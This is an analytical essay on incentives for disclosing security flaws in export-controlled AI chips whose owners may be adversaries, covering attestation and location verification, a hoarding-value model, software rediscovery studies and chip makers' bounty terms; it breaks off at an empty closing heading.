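# Vulnerability disclosure incentives when chip owners are the adversary

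## What changes when the chip's owner is the attacker?

Vulnerability disclosure means telling a product's maker about a security flaw in it. In the usual form, coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately, and the details are published once the maker has a fix available. Many makers also run a bounty programme, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. These practices developed for phones, browsers and servers, where a flaw harms the device's owner. Nearly every other part of the arrangement depends on the owner wanting the flaw fixed.

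AI chips may become an exception. Companies train and run AI models on these processors, which are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA. The United States restricts their export to China and some other countries, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Some lawmakers and researchers therefore want the chips themselves to help enforce export rules now and perhaps international AI agreements later. A governed chip is an AI chip with a mechanism meant to limit or report its use. Its owner, meaning whoever physically holds and operates it, might gain from a flaw in that mechanism and would then have little reason to tell anyone.

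### What rests on the root of trust

A regulator learns very little by querying a chip about what it is running, because software under the owner's control can return whatever answer the owner likes. Chip designers address this with a root of trust, a small part of the chip containing hardware, fixed code and keys that everything else relies on to prove what the chip is and what it runs. In a process called secure boot, the fixed code checks at power-on that the firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) carries the maker's cryptographic signature, and blocks anything else from starting. The root of trust also enables attestation, in which the chip produces a signed statement of its identity and the firmware it is running, and someone elsewhere checks it.

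*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, describes how the checking works. The chip generates a private key, which stays inside it, and a public key, which goes to the verifier. The verifier is whoever relies on the chip's measurements, such as a regulator, the chip maker or another state. The chip measures, for example, which firmware it has loaded, and signs the measurements with the private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the measurements came from that chip. NVIDIA's newest data-centre chips already do this for the company's own checking service. According to NVIDIA, the service compares the measurements with reference values that the company generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.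 If an owner can get hold of the private key, or run altered firmware that still passes as genuine, the signatures will still be valid but the verifier will learn nothing from them.

Location verification would use this machinery to estimate where a chip is. A server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs a reply, and the landmark times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 2 milliseconds puts it within 300 kilometres. Using several landmarks narrows the region, though real internet routes are slow and indirect, which makes the estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relaying figures from Georgetown University's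 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. An owner who delays the replies only makes the chip look farther away, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume the worst about any chip it cannot locate. But the timing is worthless if another chip can sign the reply, so the scheme needs every chip to hold a private key that its own owner cannot read.

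A renewable licence goes further, because it can stop the chip from working. The licence is a signed digital token that unlocks a set amount of computation. The chip meters its own work, and when the allowance runs out it slows down or shuts off until the owner obtains another licence. To reject forgeries, the chip checks the issuer's signature against a public key stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. It also keeps count of past licences so that an old one cannot be reused, and compares device numbers so that one licence cannot work on two chips. Intel already sells a related product, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain processor functions. Research on such licences for AI chips has barely begun. A flaw in the meter or the stored key would give the owner computing that regulators had not licensed and perhaps could not detect.

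### Ordinary disclosure, step by step

When someone finds a flaw in the firmware of an ordinary server chip, six things usually happen, and most of them depend on the owner wanting the chip repaired.

1. A finder discovers the flaw. The finder may be an academic or a hired tester, but may also be an engineer at a company that runs the chips. That engineer has the time and permission to look because the flaw endangers the employer, so the owner's interest is already at work here.
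2. The finder reports it privately to the maker. The maker takes the report seriously in large part because its customers, the owners, would be furious to learn that it had not.
3. An embargo begins, during which both sides keep quiet. The silence protects owners who cannot yet defend themselves. Makers sometimes brief their largest customers early, on the assumption that those customers are on the same side.
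4. The maker writes and tests a fix. This asks nothing of the owner. If the flaw lies in fixed code or in the circuitry, a full repair may have to wait for the next generation of chips.
5. Owners install the fix. The maker publishes an update and mostly relies on self-interest to do the rest. No other step assumes so much.
6. The finder or the maker publishes the details. Other engineers learn from them, and slow owners hurry up, since attackers can read too. That pressure works only on an owner who fears attackers.

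An owner who is the attacker would prefer that the chip's flaws stay unfixed, so an in-house engineer who finds one tells only their boss. If the chipmaker briefs large customers early, it may alert the party that the mechanism is supposed to constrain. The owner can leave the update uninstalled, and publishing the flaw reveals it to every other owner who had not found it. The chipmaker can still write a fix if someone with different interests has found the same flaw and reported it.

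### What the owner has that a researcher lacks

Chip security has mostly protected users from people who try to steal their secrets or hijack their machines. O'Gara and colleagues write that enforcing rules through the chip implies a different threat model, "in which the users themselves could be attackers". They conclude that protection against tampering may need to be unusually reliable, because secretly evading the rules could bring large economic or military advantages, and that regulators will want strong evidence of how much circumvention costs.

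A chip owner attacking its own hardware starts well ahead of any outside researcher. AI developers typically train frontier models on more than 100,000 top-end chips, so an owner on that scale could set aside a hundred for destructive testing and lose only about 0.1% of its computing power. It can also keep the work private for years and hire specialists as needed. An academic group may have one borrowed server and a grant about to end, and its members need to publish. The owner loses nothing by hoarding a flaw, that is, keeping it secret to use or sell. The main danger in waiting is rediscovery, when someone else independently finds the flaw and reports it. The owner's potential gain depends on what the chip would otherwise have prevented.

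An owner may also treat some flaws differently from others. A flaw that works over a network threatens the owner as much as the regulator, because a stranger could use it to steal AI models or customers' data. A physical attack, which requires having the device in hand, is little threat to a company that keeps its chips in a guarded building. For a verifier, it is close to the worst case, because the guards work for the owner, who is the attacker. An owner could therefore report and patch network flaws promptly while saying nothing about physical ones, so a good disclosure record would be weak evidence about what the owner knows of physical attacks.

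How much effort to expect from an attacker depends on the setting. O'Gara and colleagues use a three-level scale from Aarne and colleagues (2024). Attackers at the lowest level spend little and are very averse to discovery. Those at the middle level will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid detection. Those at the top level spend very heavily and do not care about being detected. Attackers at the middle level have a natural reason to hoard flaws, because a secret flaw lets them attack the chip without being noticed. Even an attacker that does not fear exposure has a reason to keep the technical details secret, because it may want the next batch of chips it buys to have the same flaw.

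### Who the owners are

A large cloud company has the most to lose, because its customers rely on the same root of trust to keep their data private and a regulator could cut it off from future chips. It has the staff to find flaws, and most of its private reasons favour reporting them. This description fits an American firm better than some others. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) cites a House committee's finding that Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. They are large clouds and lawful owners, but they answer to a government that the export rules target.

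Smaller clouds outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs are often called neoclouds. Their first concern is getting chips. New Commerce Department rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, and suppliers in the region see verification as a way to get one. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm with a hub in Malaysia, who said the firm would adopt NVIDIA's tracking tool if that helped it win approval. A neocloud that wanted to cheat might not need to exploit a flaw, because it could leave the chips where they are and rent them to a forbidden customer, which a location check cannot detect. It would have more to gain from tampering under a licence that metered computation.

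Location verification directly threatens smugglers, whose business is moving chips. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro faced an indictment in March 2026 for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. Since 2024, American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips, on suspicion of smuggling; the company says it complies with export law. Such traders probably do not run hardware laboratories, and would buy a flaw that someone else had found. They would care whether the flaw was fleet-wide, meaning that once understood it could be used on every chip of a model with little extra effort, or required new work for each chip.

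States have both the motive and the means to attack their own chips. They can pay for years of laboratory work and direct companies and universities to help. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask whether verification would hold up against states determined to conceal violations. Based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, they judge that checks built into chips will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress, and that insecure chips may need replacing. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, including monitoring devices outside the chip and whistleblower programmes, so that a secret flaw in one layer would not defeat the whole system.

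### The position in December 2026

Very little of this is in force. The main American bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on December 4, 2026 that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. As of December 5, there was no sign of a published final text or a vote. Eastland's sources described the negotiated changes as minimal, so earlier drafts are a reasonable guide to the final text.

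Huizenga, a Michigan congressman, offered one of those drafts to the House in June as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether anyone has illegally diverted exported AI chips. Signed replies to a landmark server, periodic inspections, or statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for would qualify. The draft does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing or physical changes to the hardware. It calls for later studies of stronger mechanisms, including an estimate of the cost of defeating them at scale, which is the figure a verifier most needs.

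The March committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), also required the department's final rule to include a duty to report tampering. Under the June version, the rule "may include" one. In both versions, the duty would be triggered by a failed check or by evidence that someone has tampered with a chip or tried to. An owner who had worked out an attack in private and left no such evidence would be hard to catch under that wording.

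Before Congress acted, NVIDIA announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require non-US neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA gave no start date or list of chip models, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalty for operators who don't comply.

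Fleet Intelligence is software that customers install on their own servers. When NVIDIA described the service in December 2025, it was optional. NVIDIA said that the software could only read data and could not alter the chips, and that the chips contained no tracking hardware or kill switches. The signed attestation comes from the chip's root of trust, but only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H200 chips that the US government cleared for sale to China, can run the tool without attestation. The owner also has administrator rights on the machine where the agent runs. An owner who wants to hide a chip can presumably remove the agent or never enrol the chip, but then has to explain the gap to an inspector.

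For now, few owners need a flaw in the root of trust, because they have easier ways to avoid scrutiny. Enforcement on the chip itself would change that, but it is still a proposal. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) relays that Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman, told MIT Technology Review he would introduce a bill next year requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before going online. NVIDIA opposes kill switches on principle, and its *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* describes them as single points of failure that adversaries could exploit. Owners could start looking for flaws before a licensing law passed by studying any design that the new chips would share with those already on sale.

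## When does an owner gain by keeping a flaw secret, and for how long?

An owner who finds a flaw in a governed chip can report it and give up whatever the flaw would have allowed, or keep it secret and risk that someone else will report it or use it against the owner's own machines. The formula below compares these two choices. It only illustrates which quantities matter, and its dollar figures are assumptions.

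V = N(v − h)(1 − e^(−(q + r)T)) / (q + r)

*V* is how much more the owner gains, in today's dollars, by keeping the flaw secret than by reporting it and losing the use of it. *N* is the number of chips. Each chip earns the owner *v* dollars a year by escaping the restriction, and costs the owner *h* dollars a year if others use the flaw against the owner. *T* is the chips' remaining useful life in years, and *r* is the discount rate, which makes later money count for less. *q* is the yearly rate at which the owner loses the secret, usually because an outsider finds the flaw and tells the maker, and it is the hardest quantity to estimate.

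While the secret lasts, the owner nets *N*(*v* − *h*) a year. The chance that it lasts until time *t* is e^(−qt), and a dollar received at time *t* is worth e^(−rt) today. Multiplying these three terms and summing from now until *T* gives the formula for *V*. When *q* is small, it is nearly the same as the chance of losing the secret within a year. At higher values, *q* is noticeably larger than that chance. For example, a rate of 0.50 means a 39% chance in any one year.

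Suppose an owner of 10,000 chips gains $5,000 per chip a year from a secret flaw, discounts future gains at 10% a year and will run the chips for five years. If nobody else can hurt the owner with the flaw (*h* = 0), the secret is worth about $172 million when *q* is 0.06 and $79 million when *q* is 0.50. If *q* is 0.06 but *h* is $4,000, the secret is worth $34 million. The table varies only *q*.

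| Rate of loss, *q* | Chance of losing the secret in a year | Chance that it outlasts the chips | Value of hoarding if *h* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 6% | 74% | $172 million |
| 0.145 | 13% | 48% | $144 million |
| 0.25 | 22% | 29% | $118 million |
| 0.50 | 39% | 8% | $79 million |
| 2.00 | 86% | under 0.01% | $24 million |

In the last row the flaw stays secret for six months on average, and hoarding it is still worth $24 million. Rediscovery lowers *V* but can't make it negative, because the owner keeps whatever it gained before the secret got out. *V* is negative only when *h* is larger than *v*. Otherwise, something outside the formula has to give the owner a reason to disclose, such as a penalty for having known about the flaw or a reward for reporting it that exceeds *V*. That reward would have to be far larger than any chip maker's bounty.

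The formula leaves out the cost of searching for a flaw. Suppose a laboratory costs $5 million a year and works for two years. If a usable flaw is worth $172 million to the owner, the search pays when the chance of finding one is better than about 6%. An owner with 100,000 chips, the scale of a frontier developer, would gain ten times as much and would need only about a 0.6% chance.

Owners also differ in *v*. A cloud company with a valid licence and no wish to break its terms has a *v* of about zero, so even a small *h* gives it a reason to report. At present *v* is low for nearly everyone, but an owner may keep a flaw secret because it expects a licensing law. If it expects to buy 10,000 licence-controlled chips in two years, and the flaw it has found today will also work on them, the secret is already worth about $125 million at a *q* of 0.06. If the owner thinks the law has only an even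 chance of passing, the secret is worth half as much.

If the rates are constant, an owner who gains by staying silent today will gain by staying silent until the chips retire. In practice *v* probably falls as newer chips outclass the old ones, while *h* may not, and the owner gains by disclosing once *v* drops below *h*. An owner who has scrapped its last chip of a model loses nothing by reporting the flaw, unless it hopes to find the same flaw in the next model. The maker would then learn of the flaw only after owners had made most of their use of it.

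### Flaws that need the chip in hand

For a physical attack on chips in a guarded building, *h* is close to zero. An owner who gains anything from such a flaw does better to keep it secret, so owners are most likely to hoard physical flaws.

Even a hostile owner may want a remotely usable flaw repaired. Suppose the risk of theft raises *h* to $6,000. With *v* still at $5,000 and *q* at 0.06, *V* is minus $34 million. The owner would be better off losing its ability to bypass the restriction than leaving its machines exposed. Secure boot usually prevents the owner from repairing the firmware on its own, so it has to go to the maker.

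An owner can disconnect its chips from the internet or put them behind other protections without telling anyone why, so its incentive to report a flaw depends on the harm that remains after it has defended itself. A state laboratory running an isolated cluster may face almost no harm from a flaw that would seriously threaten a commercial cloud provider. The remote flaws most likely to be reported to the maker are therefore those that threaten owners who must stay connected to serve customers.

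Some commercial clouds promise that even the operator cannot read a customer's data. A physical flaw breaks that promise because the operator has the chip. Publishing the flaw would embarrass the operator, which might lose customers until new hardware arrived. An honest operator may still prefer a repair in the long run, but it has a commercial reason to delay one, even if it never meant to evade a restriction.

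Physical flaws may also stay secret for longer, though the evidence is thin and comes from software. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. They estimated that remote exploits stayed secret for an average of 5.1 years and local ones, which require some existing access to the machine, for 7.6 years. The difference is consistent with the economics, but it was not statistically significant, and local access in software is not the same as holding a chip.

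### One flaw or ten thousand

The formula treats one discovery as opening all *N* chips at no extra cost, but that depends on the design. Rohlf (2024), in an essay on chip-based AI governance, argued that a mechanism must be extremely costly to defeat, with the cost growing at least in proportion to the number of chips. In Rohlf's examples, a programming error that lets an attacker run its own code would affect the whole fleet, while having to extract a unique key from each chip with custom hardware could make the attack much more expensive.

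We can quantify Rohlf's point by assuming that the owner must spend *c* dollars of new effort on each chip. At a *q* of 0.06 and no outside harm, a freed chip is worth about $17,200 to the owner over its five years. If *c* is $10,000, the value of the hoard falls from $172 million to $72 million. If *c* is $20,000, attacking the chips loses money even though the owner knows how to do it. At a *q* of 0.50, the break-even cost drops to about $7,900 because the owner expects less time to earn back what it spent. A designer can therefore reduce the incentive to hoard, even without finding any flaws, by making each chip require separate work to attack.

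This affects whether to build the mechanism in firmware or in circuitry. Rohlf considered firmware much cheaper and more flexible, but expected that a state-level attacker could extract it and search it for flaws, and would also target the source code. A flaw found that way is likely to affect the whole fleet. A pure hardware design would be harder to defeat, but it would cost more per chip and be harder to change later. Rohlf did not think hardware would stop a state that can buy the devices in large quantities. Quantity matters in the per-chip calculation because the owner can ruin some chips while learning, then spread that cost over thousands.

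The size of *v* also depends on what else the owner can buy. Rohlf pointed out that if some sufficiently powerful GPUs lack the mechanism, an adversary will use those. In the model, an unrestricted substitute brings *v* down towards zero, so owners have no need to hoard flaws, but the restriction also achieves little. The incentive to find and hide flaws is strongest where the restriction covers every good alternative, which is also where the restriction would be most useful.

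### How long software secrets last

The best evidence on *q* comes from software, where two groups published competing measurements in 2017. They were asking about the flaws that intelligence agencies stockpile, and the answer matters to a chip owner for much the same reason.

Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, supplied by a private group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. All the exploits used zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that had no public fix. Ablon and Bogart searched public sources to see which flaws outsiders had since discovered. For the 127 exploits with suitable dates, they used survival analysis, the method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

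*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* estimates that zero-day exploits last 6.9 years on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about a year and a half, half lasted less than about five years, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half. For an owner whose chips are useful for five years, such a secret has a roughly even chance of lasting longer than the chips.

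Ablon and Bogart also reported that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year, and this lower figure became the better known. It is hard to reconcile with an average life of 6.9 years. If secrets are lost at a constant rate, as Ablon and Bogart's survival model assumes, an average life of 6.9 years implies a *q* of 0.145, or about 13% a year. A true rate of 5.7% would mean an average life of about 17 years.

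The gap probably comes from how the yearly figure was computed. It is a median across one-year windows, in a small dataset where the yearly results varied widely. It also includes exploits of uncertain status and exploits whose flaws disappeared when developers rewrote the code. The survival analysis excluded both. Outsiders found a median of 0.87% over 90-day windows, and about 40% over the whole 14 years. The survival estimate suits the hoarding model better, and using it lowers the value of the secret from $172 million to $144 million.

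Exploits built on the few flaws BUSBY had bought from outside researchers fared worse, with seven of the nine dying after an average of 1.4 years. Seven cases are weak evidence, but the result makes sense, because when a flaw is bought, at least one more person knows about it and might reveal it or sell it again. A smuggler who buys a flaw may therefore keep it secret for less time than a state laboratory that found its own.

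Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates of rediscovery in public records. Of 2,679 serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, 12.7% had reports from at least two independent parties. The rate was 21.9% for Android, 14.0% for Firefox and 10.8% for Chrome. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that was two flaws out of 57, and the project's records were poor. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years, yet OpenSSL credited only one.

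The argument that followed was partly about plain errors. The first version of *Taking Stock*, published in July 2017, gave a rediscovery rate for Chrome flaws of 12.57% within 60 days. It also suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by America's National Security Agency (NSA) might explain up to a third of all zero-day flaws caught in use each year. Dave Aitel, who ran a cybersecurity firm, told CyberScoop that the data did not support such a broad conclusion.

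Within weeks, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, conceded two mistakes. Many of the Chrome duplicates had come from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly. They also should not have presented the NSA calculation, which was a thought experiment, as a finding. They rechecked the Chrome records by hand, and the October revision counted a duplicate only where two different parties had reported the flaw.

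The correction did not settle the disagreement, because the two teams were measuring different things. Herr and colleagues could detect a rediscovery only between the first report and the public fix, since nobody has much reason to report a flaw again after that. Their records also missed people who hoard flaws. Both gaps lower the measured rate. However, their sample contained only flaws that somebody had found and chosen to report, and these may be easier to find than the flaws in a professional attacker's collection, which would raise the rate. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, but a chip owner cannot treat that figure as the monthly risk that someone else will find a secret flaw nobody has reported yet.

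The RAND data fit the owner's situation more closely, partly because of a feature that critics saw as a weakness. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observed that Ablon and Bogart had measured how often flaws became public, whereas opponents of government secrecy mostly worry about rival agencies finding the same flaws and also keeping quiet. Public discoveries are the ones that matter to a chip owner, who loses nothing if another owner finds the same physical flaw and hides it too. The secret loses its value only when the maker or the verifier learns of the flaw and one of them can do something about it.

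Across the range of published rates, the model makes the dispute over them look less important than it did in 2017. At a *q* of 0.25, slightly above the Android figure, the example owner's secret is worth $118 million, about two-thirds of its value at a *q* of 0.06. The value would have to be far lower to change anyone's decision.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

Bounty programmes and security audits rest on the hope that outsiders will find a flaw before an attacker does, or at least soon after. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned that hope in the mid-2000s. Rescorla reasoned that disclosure has a certain cost, since it tells every attacker about the flaw while many users have yet to install the fix. Silence has a cost only if an attacker finds the flaw independently. Disclosure reduces the expected damage from intrusions only if

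p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

where *p* is the chance of rediscovery, C_priv the damage done while a few attackers exploit the flaw in secret, and C_pub the damage after it becomes public. If secret exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, *p* must exceed 80% for disclosure to pay. Rescorla deliberately tilted the assumptions towards disclosure, treating every rediscovery as one by an attacker, and still doubted that the condition usually held.

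The second half of the case concerned the supply of flaws. If researchers are depleting a limited supply, the rate of new discoveries should fall over time. Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate, which would mean that the supply is practically unlimited and that two people are very unlikely to find the same flaw.

Later work gives some reason for more optimism. In his Cambridge doctoral dissertation, Ozment found evidence that flaws in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, were being discovered at a falling rate. He also found strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently do find the same flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the probability of rediscovery to estimate how hard flaws are to find in Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox. It reported clear benefits from finding and patching flaws, because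 those that remain are harder for attackers to find.

In Rescorla's model, users are victims who eventually install the fix, so the damage from publication fades. Hostile owners of governed chips would not install it, which raises C_pub and makes Rescorla's inequality harder to satisfy. But a physical flaw in the hands of hostile owners does its damage while it is still secret, which raises C_priv and has the opposite effect. Which effect is larger depends on whether a private report lets the maker or verifier act before other owners learn of the flaw.

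### From browsers to chips

None of these studies measured *q* for an AI chip. Ablon and Bogart caution against applying their results to dissimilar data, and their own data came from a single source that did not cover the full range of software, firmware and hardware. Several features of chips would shift *q*, some up and some down.

The scarcity of AI chips should make outsiders less likely to find a physical flaw that an owner has kept secret. Anyone can test a browser on a laptop, but few people outside large companies have a high-end data-centre AI chip they can afford to ruin. Such chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to figures that O'Gara and colleagues cite. Physical attacks also need laboratory equipment, and many of the best-equipped outsiders work for other owners.

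Fixed code also rules out one of the main ways that secret software exploits stop working. The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that most of their exploits failed because of ordinary code changes, often made without anyone noticing the flaw. This had happened to 21 of the 207 exploits in the BUSBY collection. Independent rediscovery was less common. Another 13 exploits were classed as immortal because they affected products whose makers no longer issued updates. The unchangeable code in a chip's root of trust is in the same position from the day the chip leaves the factory, so a flaw there can still be discovered, but a routine update can't remove it by accident.

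The small size of a root of trust, however, could make rediscovery more likely. Rescorla noted that the chance of rediscovery can be no higher than the share of a product's flaws that people eventually find. In a made-up example, that ceiling is 7.5% for a browser if researchers find 300 of its 4,000 flaws, and 75% for a root of trust if they find three of its four. A small and heavily studied target could therefore be a bad place to keep a secret. But heavy study could also mean that the remaining flaws stay secret longer. A former manager of exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that the best sign a flaw would have a long life was that other researchers had already examined the area thoroughly, and other researchers they asked agreed.

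The most severe flaws seem to be rediscovered less often. In figures that the bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues, second parties rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of those in the next category down. Flaws that defeat a root of trust would presumably count among the most severe. Keeping source code secret may matter less than chip makers would like, since Ablon and Bogart's estimates for open and closed software were almost the same, at 6.5 and 6.9 years.

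A constant *q* also does not account for sudden increases in attention. A flaw can go unnoticed through several generations of hardware and then be found repeatedly within months, once researchers start asking the right question. Several teams independently found Meltdown and Spectre in 2017, two flaws in the processors of ordinary computers and servers that let programs read data they should not have been able to access. Fortune (2018) reported that Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero discovered both and was first to alert Intel, and that researchers at the security firm Cyberus also discovered Meltdown.

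Ablon and Bogart's interviewees described the same pattern in software, where news of one flaw leads other people to search the neighbouring code. An owner hoarding flaws is in most danger of losing one when someone publishes a different flaw in the same part of the chip. An owner that expects this might exploit its secret flaw more heavily while it can. It would also lose less by reporting the flaw quickly, and would gain some goodwill, which the formula doesn't count.

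For physical flaws, *q* is probably below the software estimates, because so few outsiders can do the work. Flaws in firmware that outsiders can obtain and study are more like ordinary software flaws, so the RAND figure of 0.145 is a reasonable starting point for them.

### What AI does to the rate of discovery

Both 2017 datasets predate AI models that can search code for flaws with little human help. Makers, independent researchers and attackers now all use such models, so the rediscovery rates in those datasets are probably too low for firmware today. Current rates have to be inferred from what drove rediscovery in the past.

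One cause of rediscovery was the use of common tools. Herr and colleagues counted it as a rediscovery when Google's automated testing system and an outside researcher found the same flaw. They argued that a widely available tool makes such overlaps more likely because attackers can run it too. Ablon and Bogart suggested, as one explanation for the low rates they found, that private exploit developers may use different techniques from public researchers and so find different flaws. They added that even deeply buried flaws could show high overlap if several groups searched in the same way.

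AI models could reduce that difference. If a maker, a university group and a hostile owner all use similar models to search the same firmware, they are likely to find many of the same flaws. If this raised *q* from 0.145 to 0.50, the value of the example owner's secret would fall from $144 million to $79 million, and its chance of outlasting the chips would fall from 48% to 8%. If the secret lasted only six months on average, its value would fall to $24 million.

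But faster discovery by everyone does not automatically favour the side that reports, because the owner can use the same tools to build up spare flaws. Ablon and Bogart thought that a few flaws in reserve might be enough for an attacker, given how long each one lasts. Suppose that AI raises *q* to 0.50 but also lets the owner find ten separate flaws, any one of which defeats the restriction. If outsiders find them independently of one another, the chance that at least one survives all five years is about 58%, which is better than the owner's chance with a single flaw at the old rate. Swarming makes independence doubtful, since whoever finds one flaw may well find others, and a small root of trust may not have ten flaws to find.

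Cheaper searches could also lead owners who never had a laboratory to look for flaws. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, and people in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that finding the flaw usually takes longer. In the earlier example, a $10 million search needed a 6% chance of success to be worthwhile. If AI makes finding flaws cheap, a much smaller chance would be enough, and an owner with a few hundred chips might try.

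The maker's best advantage is that it can search first. It has the full design and source code before the chip exists, when repairs are still cheap, and no owner can hoard a flaw that the maker removes then. After manufacture, the code fixed in the chip cannot change, but the models used to find flaws keep improving. An owner in the chip's fourth year can examine it with much better tools than the maker had when it approved the design. The maker can run those tools too and may find the same flaw, but if the flaw is in fixed code, the maker can correct it only in the next generation of chips.

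AI should help less with finding physical flaws than firmware flaws. People can use a model to study a design and choose where to look, but someone still has to test a real chip on a bench, and owners have the most chips. As makers and outside researchers found more of the firmware flaws, the attacks known only to owners would increasingly be physical.

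## What do chip makers pay outside researchers to find?

The highest reward any big chip maker advertises is $100,000, far too little to persuade an owner to give up a flaw worth millions. A bounty can still hurt the owner by encouraging other people to look for the same flaw, which raises *q*. This works only if the maker pays for the kind of flaw the owner is hiding, and NVIDIA, AMD and Intel mostly do not.

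### The published terms

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA all use Intigriti, a firm that connects companies with freelance security researchers. NVIDIA runs a public bounty for two software packages, but its programme for all NVIDIA products pays nothing. The table shows NVIDIA's terms as of autumn 2026 and AMD's and Intel's as of April 2026.

| | NVIDIA public bounty | NVIDIA all-products programme | AMD | Intel |
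|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Container Toolkit and CUDA Toolkit | All products and services | Listed EPYC, Ryzen and Radeon chips, and one software tool | Most supported Intel-branded hardware, firmware and software |
| Rewards | $150 to $15,000 | None | $500 to $30,000 | $500 to $100,000 |
| Physical attacks | Out of scope if they need access to a victim's device | Same | Out of scope if the attacker must open the case | No reward if they need physical access or an opened case |
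| Secrecy | No disclosure without written consent | Same | Same, even for reports that AMD rejects | Same as NVIDIA |
| Who may take part | Nobody living in a comprehensively sanctioned country or on a sanctions list | Adults outside US-sanctioned countries and not on US lists; no recent staff | Adults who are neither residents nor nationals of US-sanctioned countries; no recent staff | Adults living outside US-embargoed countries and not on US lists; no recent staff |

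Programmers use the CUDA Toolkit to write and run software on NVIDIA's chips, and the Container Toolkit lets them run that software in containers, which are isolated packages that can share one machine. Neither is part of the root of trust. For the CUDA Toolkit, NVIDIA mainly wants reports of flaws that let an ordinary user gain an administrator's powers. For the Container Toolkit, it rejects reports that assume the attacker already controls certain privileged parts of the system, which an owner controls from the start. NVIDIA is therefore paying people to test the barrier between an owner and the users of the owner's machines, while a governed chip depends on the barrier between the owner and the chip.

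Someone who finds a way to run altered firmware on an NVIDIA data-centre chip can report it under the all-products programme and receive public thanks. NVIDIA may also pay for such flaws privately. *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (Barlow, 2025) announced a private bounty focused on NVIDIA products and a second one for "core AI elements", both due within six months. Their scope is not public. Baker and colleagues' 2025 statement that NVIDIA had no bounty programme is now out of date, although the public bounty changes little for the root of trust.

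AMD's list of eligible products covers two generations of server processors, several desktop and laptop chips, and one series of graphics cards. It leaves out Instinct, its line of AI accelerators, so AMD pays nothing for flaws in the chips it makes that are most relevant to export controls. AMD used to pay only researchers it had invited. The reward range has not changed since AMD opened the programme to everyone, as reported in TechRadar's *AMD launches bug bounty program with some seriously big rewards*.

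Intel comes closest to paying for flaws that a hostile owner would want. It generally accepts reports about the security engine that acts as the root of trust in its processors, and about attacks by someone who controls the operating system, as an owner does. It pays up to $30,000 for firmware flaws and $100,000 for hardware flaws. But its exclusion for "Owner-Attacker & Physical Access Attacks" rules out rewards for firmware weaknesses that need physical access. Those reports don't earn reputation points either, although Intel grants them for flaws in discontinued products.

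NVIDIA's exclusion refers to physical access to "a victim's computer/device". When an owner attacks its own chip, the victim is the verifier, who may be in another country. NVIDIA would probably apply the exclusion anyway, but the wording shows that the company had in mind an attacker who targets someone else's device.

### What the finder has to accept

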